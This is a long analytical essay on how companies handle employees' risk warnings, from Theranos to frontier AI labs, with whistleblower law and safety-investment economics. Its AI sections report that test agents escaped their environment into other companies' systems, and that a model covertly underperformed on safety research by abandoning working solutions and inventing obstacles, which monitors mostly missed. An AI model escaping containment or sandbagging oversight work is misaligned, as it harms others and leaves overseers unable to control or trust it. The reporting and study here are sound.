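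Theranos at first proposed to cancel the Edison's results only for periods when repeated readings of the same sample varied by more than 30 percent, although the usual limit for a precise test is 10 percent. CMS rejected its response as incomplete and said it showed "a lack of understanding" of the rules. Kingshuk Das, a new laboratory director Holmes had hired to deal with the inspection, told her that the machines had apparently not worked "from the very beginning". She blamed poor laboratory practice instead. In March 2016 the company cancelled all 50,000 to 60,000 Edison results from 2014 and 2015. It closed its laboratories later that year and dissolved in 2018.

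The inspection shows why it matters that employees can report concerns outside the company. In 2013, regulators saw only the machines Theranos wanted them to see, and they did not stop its use of the Edison. CMS investigated Cheung's complaint together with a routine check of the laboratory's certificate, so inspectors might have come anyway, but she could tell them what to look for. David Lochridge's complaint about OceanGate never led to an inspection.

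Balwani later argued that Cheung should not have been allowed to testify that the Edison was unreliable, because she was not an expert. The appeals court disagreed, using the trial judge's comparison with a toaster. If every toaster of one model keeps burning the bread, an ordinary user can conclude that something is wrong with the model.

### The mission and the people who refused

Holmes said she wanted to save lives by catching illness early. Tourish and Willmott (2023), in *Despotic Leadership and Ideological Manipulation at Theranos*, argue that the company's leaders used this noble purpose to demand consent from staff. In what they call "hegemonic totalism", leaders promote a single grand ideal, then use it to justify intimidation, deception and secrecy. Employees need only act as though they believe in the ideal, so a workforce that appears committed may include many doubters.

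On this account, an engineer who asks for a delay seems to stand between patients and a life-saving invention, so managers can shame her without discussing her data. But she can also appeal to the mission, because a wrong HIV result is plainly a failure to save lives. Tourish and Willmott also think that values from outside work, such as those of family or religion, limit leaders' control. Values from his medical training might explain why Rosendorff objected so persistently. Theranos also fired people and threatened lawsuits, so Tourish and Willmott's evidence cannot show how much the mission added to the effect of these more direct threats.

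McGinn's standard for judging the employees is that scientists and engineers should avoid causing harm, try to prevent harm from work they understand, try to warn people at risk, and serve their employer's legitimate interests. By this standard, Maxwell's letter served Theranos's interests, even though it was unwelcome. McGinn considers going public a last resort, but he thinks Shultz was right to do it after top managers had twice rejected his concerns.

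Among the objectors at Theranos, Arriola asked for a pause, Moore ran his own trial, Cheung quietly substituted a better test, and Rosendorff kept copies of his e-mails. Cheung's substitution protected one patient from a bad result, but the testing ended only because evidence reached people outside the company. McGinn deliberately left out employees who went along with the leaders, so his cases cannot show what share of the roughly 800 staff at the company's peak saw a problem and kept quiet.

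### Does a crime tell us anything about honest optimists?

One objection to drawing lessons from Theranos is that Holmes was a criminal and most founders are not. The objection is right about much of the case. An honest optimist would not put Pfizer's logo on her own report, and Holmes altered the drug companies' reports in April 2010, more than three years before the launch she could not deliver. This timing does not rule out that, in the company's first years, she was a hopeful founder who missed a promise and started hiding the gap, but it makes Theranos weak evidence that optimism turns into fraud.

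The Theranos case is better evidence about how a company can miss warnings. Even an honest founder would have had fewer chances to discover that she was wrong if departments did not share information, the board lacked laboratory expertise and the people who knew most resigned. Nondisclosure agreements can also silence staff at a company whose leaders mean well.

Honest founders also face the pressure that Gangakhedkar described. A company with a few weeks of cash and a payment that depends on a launch date has a reason to ignore an engineer's warning. An honest founder in that position could still tell the customer the truth and ask for more time. Holmes could have done the same, and Walgreens could then have judged the risk.

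### Judging from famous failures

People study Theranos and OceanGate because they failed, which can make ignored warnings seem more common than they are. Suppose 1,000 companies each receive an equally serious warning. Eight hundred hear it, and 4 of them still have a disaster. The other 200 dismiss or conceal it, and 20 of them have a disaster. A writer who studies only the 24 disasters will find ignored warnings in 20 of them, or 83 percent, even though only 20 percent of the companies ignored their warnings.

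After a disaster, investigators search years of e-mails for warnings, and most large companies probably have some in theirs. Nobody searches the files of a company whose product worked, so any correct warnings that its managers acted on stay unknown. Tourish and Willmott acknowledge that Theranos is an extreme case, and conjecture that milder versions of the same control are common in workplaces.

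Famous failures can show how something happened, but not how often it happens. The CMS figure for hematology comes closer to showing how common a problem is, because it covers thousands of ordinary laboratories. It suggests that Theranos was unusually bad, but it measures laboratory quality, not how managers treated staff who complained.

Even a broad sample of startups can miss successful concealment. In June 2014, two months after Cheung resigned, Holmes was on the cover of *Fortune*, and a researcher comparing failed startups with successful ones would have counted Theranos among the successes. Studying only failed companies exaggerates how often companies ignore warnings, but missing concealed cases makes the problem look rarer than it is, and nobody knows which error is larger.

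## Risk reporting in AI companies

Theranos used secrecy agreements to keep former employees quiet. OpenAI also had agreements for departing employees, and until 2024 these barred anyone who signed from mentioning that the agreement existed.

The fifth premise is that frontier AI companies share the features of startups, so their staff under-report risks. Whether they share those features varies by company.

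### How far AI companies are still startups

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams belong to large listed corporations that can fund research with advertising revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic look more like startups, since they depend on outside investors and pay staff partly in shares. In March 2025 OpenAI completed a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese company SoftBank. Fortune reported that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of that year to receive the full amount.

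Company shares can make up most of an employee's wealth. Daniel Kokotajlo, who spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, said his shares made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. He may not be typical, but anyone in his position has a strong reason to hope that the company is safe, much as Enron's employees had reason to hope that their company was sound.

Founder control is harder to classify. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the company's chief executive and one of its founders, so he did not control the board. But the firing was brief (House Oversight Committee, 2026), and he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. The employees gave him more protection than the board's votes alone would suggest.

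OpenAI and its rivals are most like startups in their speed. They release new models several times a year, and OpenAI employees have complained more than once that leaders put the release schedule ahead of warnings from staff.

### Shares in exchange for silence

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign exit agreements promising never to criticise the company. If they refused, they could lose their vested shares, whereas an engineer who resigns from an ordinary startup normally forfeits only unvested options. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that advises staff at AI companies, is the fullest account of these agreements.

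Suppose a departing employee has $1 million in vested shares and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the company will cancel them if she refuses to sign an agreement not to criticize it. Most people in her position would sign, because refusing would cost $100,000 on average and preserve only the right to make criticisms they may never want to make. The secrecy clause protected the arrangement by preventing people who had signed from warning recruits about it.

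Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign its exit agreement, putting an estimated $1.7 million to $2 million at risk. He wanted to keep the right to speak, though he was not sure what he would want to say. On 17 May the news site Vox published an investigation of the agreements. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours, and the next day Altman announced that the company would not take back anyone's vested shares. He apologised and said he had not known about the provision, although Vox reported that senior leaders, including him, had signed off on it.

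OpenAI also told former staff that it had never cancelled any vested shares. If so, the threat to cancel them worked without OpenAI carrying it out. More than 500 people may have signed non-disparagement terms, and five have said publicly that the company has released them. Some version of the threat had existed since 2017, and OpenAI dropped it within a day of the press coverage. Anthropic's standard severance agreements also had non-disparagement terms. It began removing them in June 2024 and said it would not enforce the old ones.

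### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The four current OpenAI employees who signed it did so anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name, and he still leads a research team there.

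The signatories asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism, to set up anonymous reporting, and to support a culture of open criticism. Their fourth and most contentious request was that companies not retaliate against employees who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reproduced their argument that ordinary whistleblower protection covers reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared involved nothing illegal.

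Letting an employee go public when other processes fail leaves her to decide when they have failed, and competitors or foreign governments could read whatever she published. OpenAI distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets and cites national security as a reason. Both sides have a fair point, and an independent body that could receive confidential evidence without publishing it would resolve much of what worries each side. In reply to the letter, OpenAI mentioned the anonymous hotline it had opened in April and its board's new safety committee.

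In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's nondisclosure agreements broke federal whistleblower law by preventing staff from warning regulators. The SEC has not publicly disclosed any action. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* reports that five senators, led by Brian Schatz, wrote to Altman after the complaint. Their questions, which Schatz's office published, included whether OpenAI itself followed the non-retaliation rules it imposed on its suppliers. OpenAI published its own policy that October.

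### OpenAI's policy for raising concerns

The current version, which OpenAI (2026) issued on 12 January, applies to contractors and interns as well as employees. It separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, so an employee can raise one without alleging that anyone broke a rule.

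| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Where to start | A manager, HR, Legal, Compliance or the anonymous line | Ordinary discussion at work, then Compliance or the anonymous line |
| What reviewers try to find out | Whether someone broke a law or a company rule | Whether the right people are deciding with enough information |
| Formal investigation | Yes | No |
| Reply | Acknowledgement in 2 business days, an update within 30 days, then the outcome as far as privacy and law allow | Notice that the review has ended |

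The Compliance team consults subject experts about AI safety concerns. It may conclude that the right people have already considered a concern, or pass it to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's safety committee.

Suppose the battery company had this policy. If the head of hardware had deleted the failed trials, the review should catch it, because the chief executive would have decided without enough information. If the chief executive had seen all the trials and still put the chance of fires at 1 percent, the reviewers could find that the right person had decided on sufficient evidence, and close the case. The process is better at detecting concealment than overoptimism. Reviewers also don't have to tell the engineer why they rejected her concern, so she could go through the whole process without getting the reasoned answer she needs to be heard.

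OpenAI prohibits retaliation, which it defines to include subtle forms such as isolating someone. The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", a necessary exception that a hostile manager could abuse. The policy protects anyone who reasonably believes a concern needs attention, even if the concern turns out to be wrong, but not anyone who knowingly makes a false report.

OpenAI's policy lets staff take concerns to any public authority, including the SEC, Congress and California's attorney general, without telling the company first. It gives no similar permission for contacting journalists or outside safety researchers, except where EU law applies. In announcing the policy, OpenAI (2026) added that its confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. The policy's examples of misconduct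 include "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" and using unapproved communication channels. An employee who discusses a danger with an outside expert on a private messaging app could therefore be breaking the rules while raising a genuine concern.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged the expanded policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company had made public. OpenAI had fully or partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations on the earlier, three-page version. AIWI still found no right of appeal, no clear independence from company lawyers and executives, and no sign that employees could enforce the promise of protection in court. It acknowledged that OpenAI may do better in practice than the policy shows.

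AIWI advises employees to see an independent lawyer before reporting a serious concern internally. It cites research finding that internal whistleblowers account for over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal law. That figure does not show that internal reporting is riskier, because the comparison also depends on how many whistleblowers report internally. If 95 of every 100 did, outside reporters would face about twice the rate of retaliation. The advice is still sensible, because a lawyer can check which laws apply before the employee reports.

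### Other companies and their ratings

By January 2026, Anthropic had released a policy for reporting breaches of its own safety framework and promised to publish its full whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI had published no such policy. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, rates whether they have promised not to use secrecy agreements against safety whistleblowers. In its January 2026 ratings, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored 0.

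These scores measure what companies have stated publicly. The institute also keeps a record of disputes, which is even harder to turn into a ranking because a company whose employees complain in public will have a worse record than one whose employees never dare to. It found no public reports of retaliation or leaks at DeepSeek or Z.ai, whose staff may be content or too afraid to talk to anyone.

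Employees of AI companies have also raised concerns other than danger from AI. At Alibaba, an employee publicly accused her manager of sexual assault after her internal complaints produced no result, and the company fired her in 2021 for "spreading false information". Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director. A British member of parliament said that she faced a $50,000 fine for every breach of the order silencing her. Meta replied that she had signed the agreement voluntarily.

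The entries for OpenAI and Anthropic list no incidents since the summer of 2025 and are now out of date. *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a press release from the advocacy group Demand Progress, cites a February 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had fired a safety executive who had warned against a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI gave a different reason for the dismissal, which the executive disputed.

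### Two warnings before the incident

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into other companies' systems. Two employees had e-mailed executives months earlier to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time, and they added no new precautions. This account comes from the opening of a *New York Times* article, reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026).

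The employees raised their concerns with people who had the power to act, but the reply they got would have suited almost any warning. The e-mails, as the newspaper describes them, contain no comparison of the downsides of a delay with the harm it might prevent, though the executives may have made that comparison elsewhere.

Later work suggests that better monitoring might have helped. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that in October OpenAI replayed the main break-in with new monitors, which flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. An attack is easier to catch when its details are already known, so the result probably overstates how well the monitors would catch a new one.

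Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people who said that employees had raised concerns about the company's security with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device planted in an executive conference room. The discovery makes the employees' concern look reasonable, though former employees may remember their warnings as clearer than they were.

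### Three dismissals in October

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Balesni and Korbak had helped to investigate the summer's incident. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI had allowed METR and the research group Redwood Research to examine its records.

The investigation that led to the firings began after *The Information* published an article on 1 September about a design in OpenAI's Astra model that reportedly improves performance but makes the model's reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI suspected a leak. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises the *Wall Street Journal*'s account, OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock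 their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, a private messaging app. The company reportedly found disappearing messages to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood.

OpenAI says the three fired employees more than once broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In an internal memo the company gave NPR, an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

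The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company, and deny leaking to *The Information*. By their accounts, OpenAI gave each of them a different reason for the firing. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak said OpenAI told him, without details and never in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said she was told it was because she had opened an executive's e-mail. She had received access for recruiting work, and says she later asked IT to remove it, which it never did.

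On 8 October they published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leaders, complaining that such abrupt firings "are chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*). They asked the company to preserve its ability to monitor its models' reasoning, to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, and to let staff talk openly with outside researchers. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations.

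Both sides agree that OpenAI fired the researchers, that it cited the handling of information as its reason, and that the researchers' recommendations were good. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company gave no more specific reason.

Outsiders have not seen the messages, and some may no longer exist. Even if the messages proved that the three had broken the rules, OpenAI could still have enforced the rules against them because they were outspoken. Testing this would require knowing how the company treated other people who did the same things. If 40 employees had broken the same rules, 10 of them outspoken about safety, and the company had chosen three of the 40 at random, the chance that all three would be outspoken would be only about 1 in 80. But the suspected leak was about how visible a model's reasoning is, so anyone investigating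 it would naturally have started with people who campaigned on that subject, and the result could look like retaliation even if nobody intended any.

The company also had better reasons than most to be strict about secrets, because its conference room had been bugged and governments and rivals were interested in its designs. But OpenAI has faced a similar dispute before. In April 2024 it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

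Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October and asked him to answer by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. According to Constantin, they noted that OpenAI had left the two employees' warnings out of its August reply to an earlier letter about its security.

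The firings may affect people who still work at OpenAI, whatever the company's motives were. Employees who do not know which rule their colleagues broke can't tell how to avoid breaking it, so their safest course is to stop talking to outsiders altogether. OpenAI could easily have given a written explanation, with confidential details removed, which would have reduced their fear of breaking the rule.

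### What the law protects

Most American employees work "at will", which means an employer can dismiss them for almost any reason the law does not forbid. The Dodd-Frank Act bars retaliation against employees who report fraud to the SEC, but the Supreme Court has ruled that it does not protect those who report only inside the company. Many dangers from AI would not count as securities violations anyway.

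California has the most relevant state law in force. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks when they report breaches of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly an AI incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with power to deal with the problem.

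If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. That rule addresses the main difficulty with the October firings because the company, not the employee, has the records of how it treated everyone else. But the rule would apply only if she had reported to one of the listed recipients, which do not include METR or Redwood.

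| | Concerns covered | Telling an outside safety group |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy | Any good-faith worry about harm from its AI | Not protected |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic danger, or breaches of the act | Not protected |
| EU whistleblower directive | Breaches of EU law | Protected only in limited circumstances |

The act also requires large developers' internal channels to let these employees report anonymously, give them monthly updates, and report to officers and directors every quarter. AIWI found no commitment to monthly updates or quarterly reports in OpenAI's policy, and no separate route for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may follow these rules without having written them into the policy. Nobody outside the government can yet tell how often staff use the law, because the attorney general's first annual summary of their reports is not due until 2027.

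New York's general whistleblower law covers a wider range of dangers than SB 53, because it protects workers who tell a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. From 1 January 2027, the state's RAISE Act will also require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). An Illinois law takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Staff might also be able to raise concerns with auditors who interview them.

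The EU's directive on whistleblowers protects contractors, job applicants, shareholders and former employees as well as current staff. According to an appendix to OpenAI's policy, they can go to the press or a civil society group if the company or an authority failed to act in time, or if they reasonably believe that the danger is imminent, that an authority would expose them to retaliation, or that someone may destroy the evidence. This comes close to what the signatories of the right-to-warn letter wanted, but the directive covers breaches of law, and they were mostly worried about dangers that no law yet addressed. The EU's code of practice for AI companies lists an annual reminder of the company's whistleblower policy as an example of a healthy risk culture.

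The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with bipartisan support in May 2025, would help most with that gap in the United States, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would protect good-faith reports of security vulnerabilities, among other things, and make restrictive secrecy agreements unenforceable. Employees could sue in court instead of going to private arbitration, and could win double back pay.

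### Google and the startup explanation

Google, an established company, has also had many of these disputes, which is evidence against startup culture as their cause. The Future of Life Institute describes repeated conflicts between Google and employees who raised ethical or scientific objections, including high-profile dismissals that Google often framed as security or academic disputes. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led an AI ethics team there, left during a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two months later Google fired her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files outside the company.

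Mitchell's case closely resembles the October firings, including the reason the company gave, even though Google was more than twenty years old at the time. Disputes over information are likely wherever people study the dangers of a secret and valuable product, because the evidence for their concerns is often confidential. This explanation fits both companies better than optimism culture does.

According to Demand Progress, Reuters reported in January 2026 that Meta employees had warned that Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, had rejected parental controls for its chatbots. The case is ambiguous because Meta is an old and very profitable company, but Zuckerberg still controls a majority of shareholders' votes. Founder control may therefore affect how a company responds to warnings more than its age does, as the research on fraud also suggested.

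There is also reason to doubt that AI staff under-report risks in general. NPR reports that in July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. Few industries have had so many employees publicly call for slower work on their main product. But signing a general warning with a thousand others is much safer than telling an executive that a particular test is inadequate, and the letter does not show how often employees raise such specific concerns.

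### When danger is part of the pitch

A founder who warned customers that her batteries might cause house fires would sell few of them. But when an AI leader warns that future models might threaten humanity, investors may see a reason to buy shares, because the warning also implies that the models will be extraordinarily powerful. Such warnings can therefore act as hype, even when the leader is sincere.

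Leaders who talk about catastrophe might make it easier for staff to speak up, because an employee who worries about it is agreeing with them. Employees can also quote the company's mission back to their managers, as Theranos staff could. Specific concerns are harder to raise, because a warning that next month's model has poor monitoring could delay a release, whereas a general warning that AI could be dangerous causes a company little disruption.

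Anthropic is the clearest test because concern about AI risk is central to how it presents itself. It has done better than its rivals on the published ratings, and it publicly supported SB 53. Despite its safety mission, its severance agreements included non-disparagement terms, the kind that silence former staff, until 2024. After the 2026 incident at OpenAI, an Anthropic researcher resigned and gave dire warnings about where the technology was heading. The resignation does not prove that Anthropic ignored anyone, because a company can listen to employees and still do things they disagree with.

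In April 2026 Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations. It limited access because of a leap in the model's hacking ability, and wanted those organisations to use it to secure their software. Holding back a product costs sales, so the decision is some evidence that a danger can change a plan. It was also excellent publicity, because it presented Anthropic as having a model too powerful for general release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. By June Anthropic was selling a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The danger was at least partly real, but nobody has shown that an employee's objection led to the limits, so the case provides little evidence of how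 Anthropic treats staff who raise concerns.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) is better evidence. Staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles when they asked it to help with safety research. OpenAI tested this on matched coding tasks. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the work was described as safety research, and about 16 percent when it was described as research to make models more capable. The company's monitors had mostly missed the behaviour. OpenAI published the findings in November, a month after the firings, and admitted that it had not found the exact cause.

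In this case, people inside the company saw a problem, someone tested it properly, and the result became public even though it was embarrassing. This nearly meets the definition of a concern being heard, and it happened at the company with the most disputed record. But the staff were reporting a model's behaviour, and no executive had to admit to a bad decision, whereas the two employees who questioned the monitoring of tests were criticising their own leaders' choice, and a release date depended on it.

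## Safety investment in AI startups

The two OpenAI employees who questioned the monitoring of tests were in effect asking for more safety investment. The fifth premise is that AI companies' leaders invest too little in safety. Checking it requires measuring the money, staff, computing power and time that go into safety, and deciding how much would be enough.

### Four measures

Money is the most obvious measure of safety investment, but each company decides which spending counts as safety. For example, a filter that stops a chatbot from insulting customers reduces one kind of harm and also protects sales. One AI company might count it as safety and another as product development, so two companies with identical budgets could report very different safety spending.

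The number of safety staff is an incomplete measure of an AI company's safety investment, because researchers also need resources such as computing power. A company with 100 safety researchers, but only enough computing power for 20 of them to run experiments at a time, may get no more experiments done than a rival with 20 well-equipped researchers.

Companies can report a safety team's computing power as an amount or as a share of the company's total, and the two can move in opposite directions. A team that gets 10 units out of 100 one year and 20 out of 400 the next has twice the computing power but half the share. An old chip may also count the same as a new one that does several times the work.

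Testing time is the period between finishing a model and releasing it. A company can make it look longer by testing an early version while engineers are still changing the model. Even if the company reports the period accurately, testing does little good when nobody will move the launch date regardless of the results. A shorter period can be harmless if the company has automated its tests.

All four metrics measure effort, which is only loosely related to how much harm a company prevents. For example, OceanGate could have protected *Titan* from frost with a cheap cover.

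### A precaution that costs $30 million

Suppose an AI startup is worth $1 billion, and each year there is a 2 percent chance that its product will do $10 billion of harm. For $30 million a year, the company could cut the chance to 1 percent. Expected harm would fall from $200 million to $100 million a year, so each year society would gain $100 million from $30 million of spending.

Suppose an AI startup worth $1 billion could spend $30 million a year on safety to cut the annual chance of a $10 billion harm by one percentage point. This would prevent $100 million of harm a year on average, but the company would gain much less. If the harm happens, the company goes bankrupt, its shareholders lose $1 billion, and the victims bear the other $9 billion. The safety spending therefore saves the shareholders only $10 million a year on average. Founders who judge the danger correctly but care only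 about the company's value will refuse to spend the $30 million.

If the founders believe the chance is a tenth as high, they would expect the precaution to cut it from 0.2 to 0.1 percent. The table shows how much they would then expect the company to gain each year, before subtracting the cost of the precaution.

| | Founders judge the chance correctly | Founders think it is a tenth as high |
|---|---|---|
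| Company can lose only its own $1bn | $10m | $1m |
| Company would pay for all $10bn of harm | $100m | $10m |

After its cost, the precaution is worth $30 million to the founders only if they judge the chance of harm correctly and the company would pay for all the harm. Bad incentives and optimism each cut the benefit before costs to a tenth, and either is enough to stop the spending. Correcting the founders' optimism alone would raise that benefit from $1 million to $10 million, still less than the precaution costs. Low safety investment is therefore poor evidence of optimism culture, because realistic founders might invest just as little.

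The incentive problem is a reason to expect startups to invest less in safety than large corporations do. A corporation worth $50 billion would have to pay the whole $10 billion, so it would gain the full $100 million from the precaution. But if the harm could reach $500 billion, the corporation, like the startup, would have only a tenth of the loss at stake.

The founders may also be right. If the true chance is 0.2 percent, the precaution costs $30 million and saves society $10 million, so they should refuse it. A critic who calls their safety investment too low disagrees with them about a probability, and experience is slow to show who is right. A company with a 2 percent yearly chance of disaster has an 82 percent chance of avoiding one for ten years, compared with 98 percent for a company with a 0.2 percent yearly chance, so ten years without a disaster are only weak evidence for the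 founders' view.

### What liability and insurance would change

A law that made the company liable for all $10 billion would have little effect by itself, because the founders would still have only $1 billion to lose. Compulsory insurance could work better. If an insurer had to cover the full $10 billion and judged the risk correctly, it would charge about $200 million a year without the precaution and $100 million with it, ignoring its own costs and profit. The company would then spend $30 million on the precaution to save $100 million in premiums. It would do so even if the founders thought the insurer greatly overestimated the risk, because the premium depends on the insurer's estimate, not theirs.

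However, the insurer would need to estimate the chance of a disaster that may never have happened before, and to check that the precaution was in place. It might also not agree to cover the full amount. If it covered $1 billion, the precaution would cut the premium by only $10 million, and the founders, who think it would save them at most another $1 million, would still refuse to take it. The cover would have to reach about $2.9 billion to change their minds.

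Premiums might also force the company to close, since even with the precaution it would pay $130 million a year in total. Closing would be the right result if the product were worth less than that to its owners and customers together. Otherwise, society would lose a useful product. A regulator could instead require the precaution. This would also work whatever the founders believed, but the regulator would have to know which precautions are worth their cost.

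### What founders tell investors

Founders of small AI companies usually worry less about a $10 billion disaster than about their next funding round, and investors may not be able to tell careful work from careless work. In *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 people at 20 early-stage American AI startups in fields such as healthcare, fitness and business analytics. The interviewees wanted to do rigorous science, but thought that investors and clients either lacked the knowledge to appreciate it or did not care. When two of them presented the scientific merits of their product, investors dismissed it as a "science project" or a "high school project".

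The founders' public claims differed from what they did at work. They called their products AI because the label impressed people, although many founders thought it had no precise meaning. One explained that accuracy had to appear as 90 percent or above, and that people who see a nine "don't even think about what it's measuring". If the figure was too low, the company could switch from "top 3" to "top 5" accuracy, which counts the model as correct if the right answer is among its five best guesses. A medical tool whose first guess is right 70 percent of the time might reach 92 percent on that measure.

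Another founder had trained his models on varied data so that they would work for more kinds of people, and this made his company look worse than its competitors. Suppose two startups make tools that read photographs of skin. One trains and tests its tool on pictures from a single clinic and reports 95 percent accuracy. The other uses pictures from twenty clinics, with different cameras and patients, and reports 88 percent. In a new hospital, the first tool might drop to 75 percent while the second stays at 88. An investor who compares only the reported figures will choose the first company, so the second loses the investment after paying for better data.

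Winecoff and Watkins call the gap between talk and practice "concealment", a term from organisation theory for a company's outward show of conforming. Much of this gap is closer to performed optimism, since nobody had raised a danger that the founders then hid. It would become concealment of a risk concern if a hospital bought the tool because of the 92 percent figure and would have refused it at 70 percent.

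The founders had some freedom to resist pressure from investors and clients. Several avoided venture capital because they expected investors to push them to grow too fast. One recalled investors at an earlier startup who "wanted to hype things up, get a lot of press, make a splash". Five used crowdfunding, which gives investors little control. One had refused clients' requests that conflicted with the company's values.

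Regulation had mixed effects. Founders mostly welcomed privacy rules but complained about the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical AI in the United States. One founder dropped a product she believed could save lives for a more profitable one, partly because approval was so costly. Others looked for gaps in the rules.

The evidence that founders were rigorous in private is weak because it comes from their own accounts of their work. Winecoff and Watkins did not interview investors, and few founders could name a concrete benefit from using the AI label. Rady and colleagues later found that hype went with higher valuations up to a point, which supports what the founders thought investors wanted. Winecoff and Watkins do not claim that their small sample represents AI startups in general.

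### "Just a prototype"

Some developers see a possible harm and do nothing about it, even without pressure from investors. For *This is Just a Prototype*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight people on three Finnish healthcare projects. The projects were building a statistical tool to detect people at risk of social marginalisation, a speech-based diagnostic tool, and an indoor navigation tool. Vakkuri and colleagues chose healthcare because they expected developers there to take ethics more seriously than most.

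None of the three teams had discussed how its system might affect the people it was meant for. One system could influence diagnoses of memory illness, and people could take its test without supervision. When interviewers asked about harms, the developers could name several, but these concerns had not changed how they worked. "It is just a prototype," one said. Another admitted that the marginalisation tool might lead a region to misdirect funds, but said "no one is going to die because of it". Two of the teams relied on components made by others that they did not fully understand, and only one had taken steps to monitor errors once people were using the system.

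The excuse would be reasonable for a prototype that never left the laboratory, but customers were testing these prototypes. Design choices in a prototype also tend to carry over into the finished product, where they are expensive to change. If the battery company's engineers treat the switch as a placeholder, they may find six weeks before launch that the casing has been built around it.

These developers seem not to have thought about the harms until someone asked. As far as the interviews show, they were not afraid to speak and had not been overruled. This suggests that asking developers about harms would be an easy remedy, though some may have made up answers to be polite to the interviewer. Without discussing ethics, the teams also documented their decisions and tracked changes to the code, which would help an investigator find out later who had decided what.

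Vakkuri and colleagues call the projects "startup-like" because their teams were short of time and money and built prototypes by experiment. The researchers did not compare these projects with ones at established companies, and people there might have given the same answers.

### Principles and what they cost

Many AI startups have written ethics principles. Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022), in *Ethical AI Development*, surveyed 225 AI startups around the world in early 2021. The average firm was about four years old and had 36 employees. Of the 160 firms used for the main figures, 58 percent had ethics principles.

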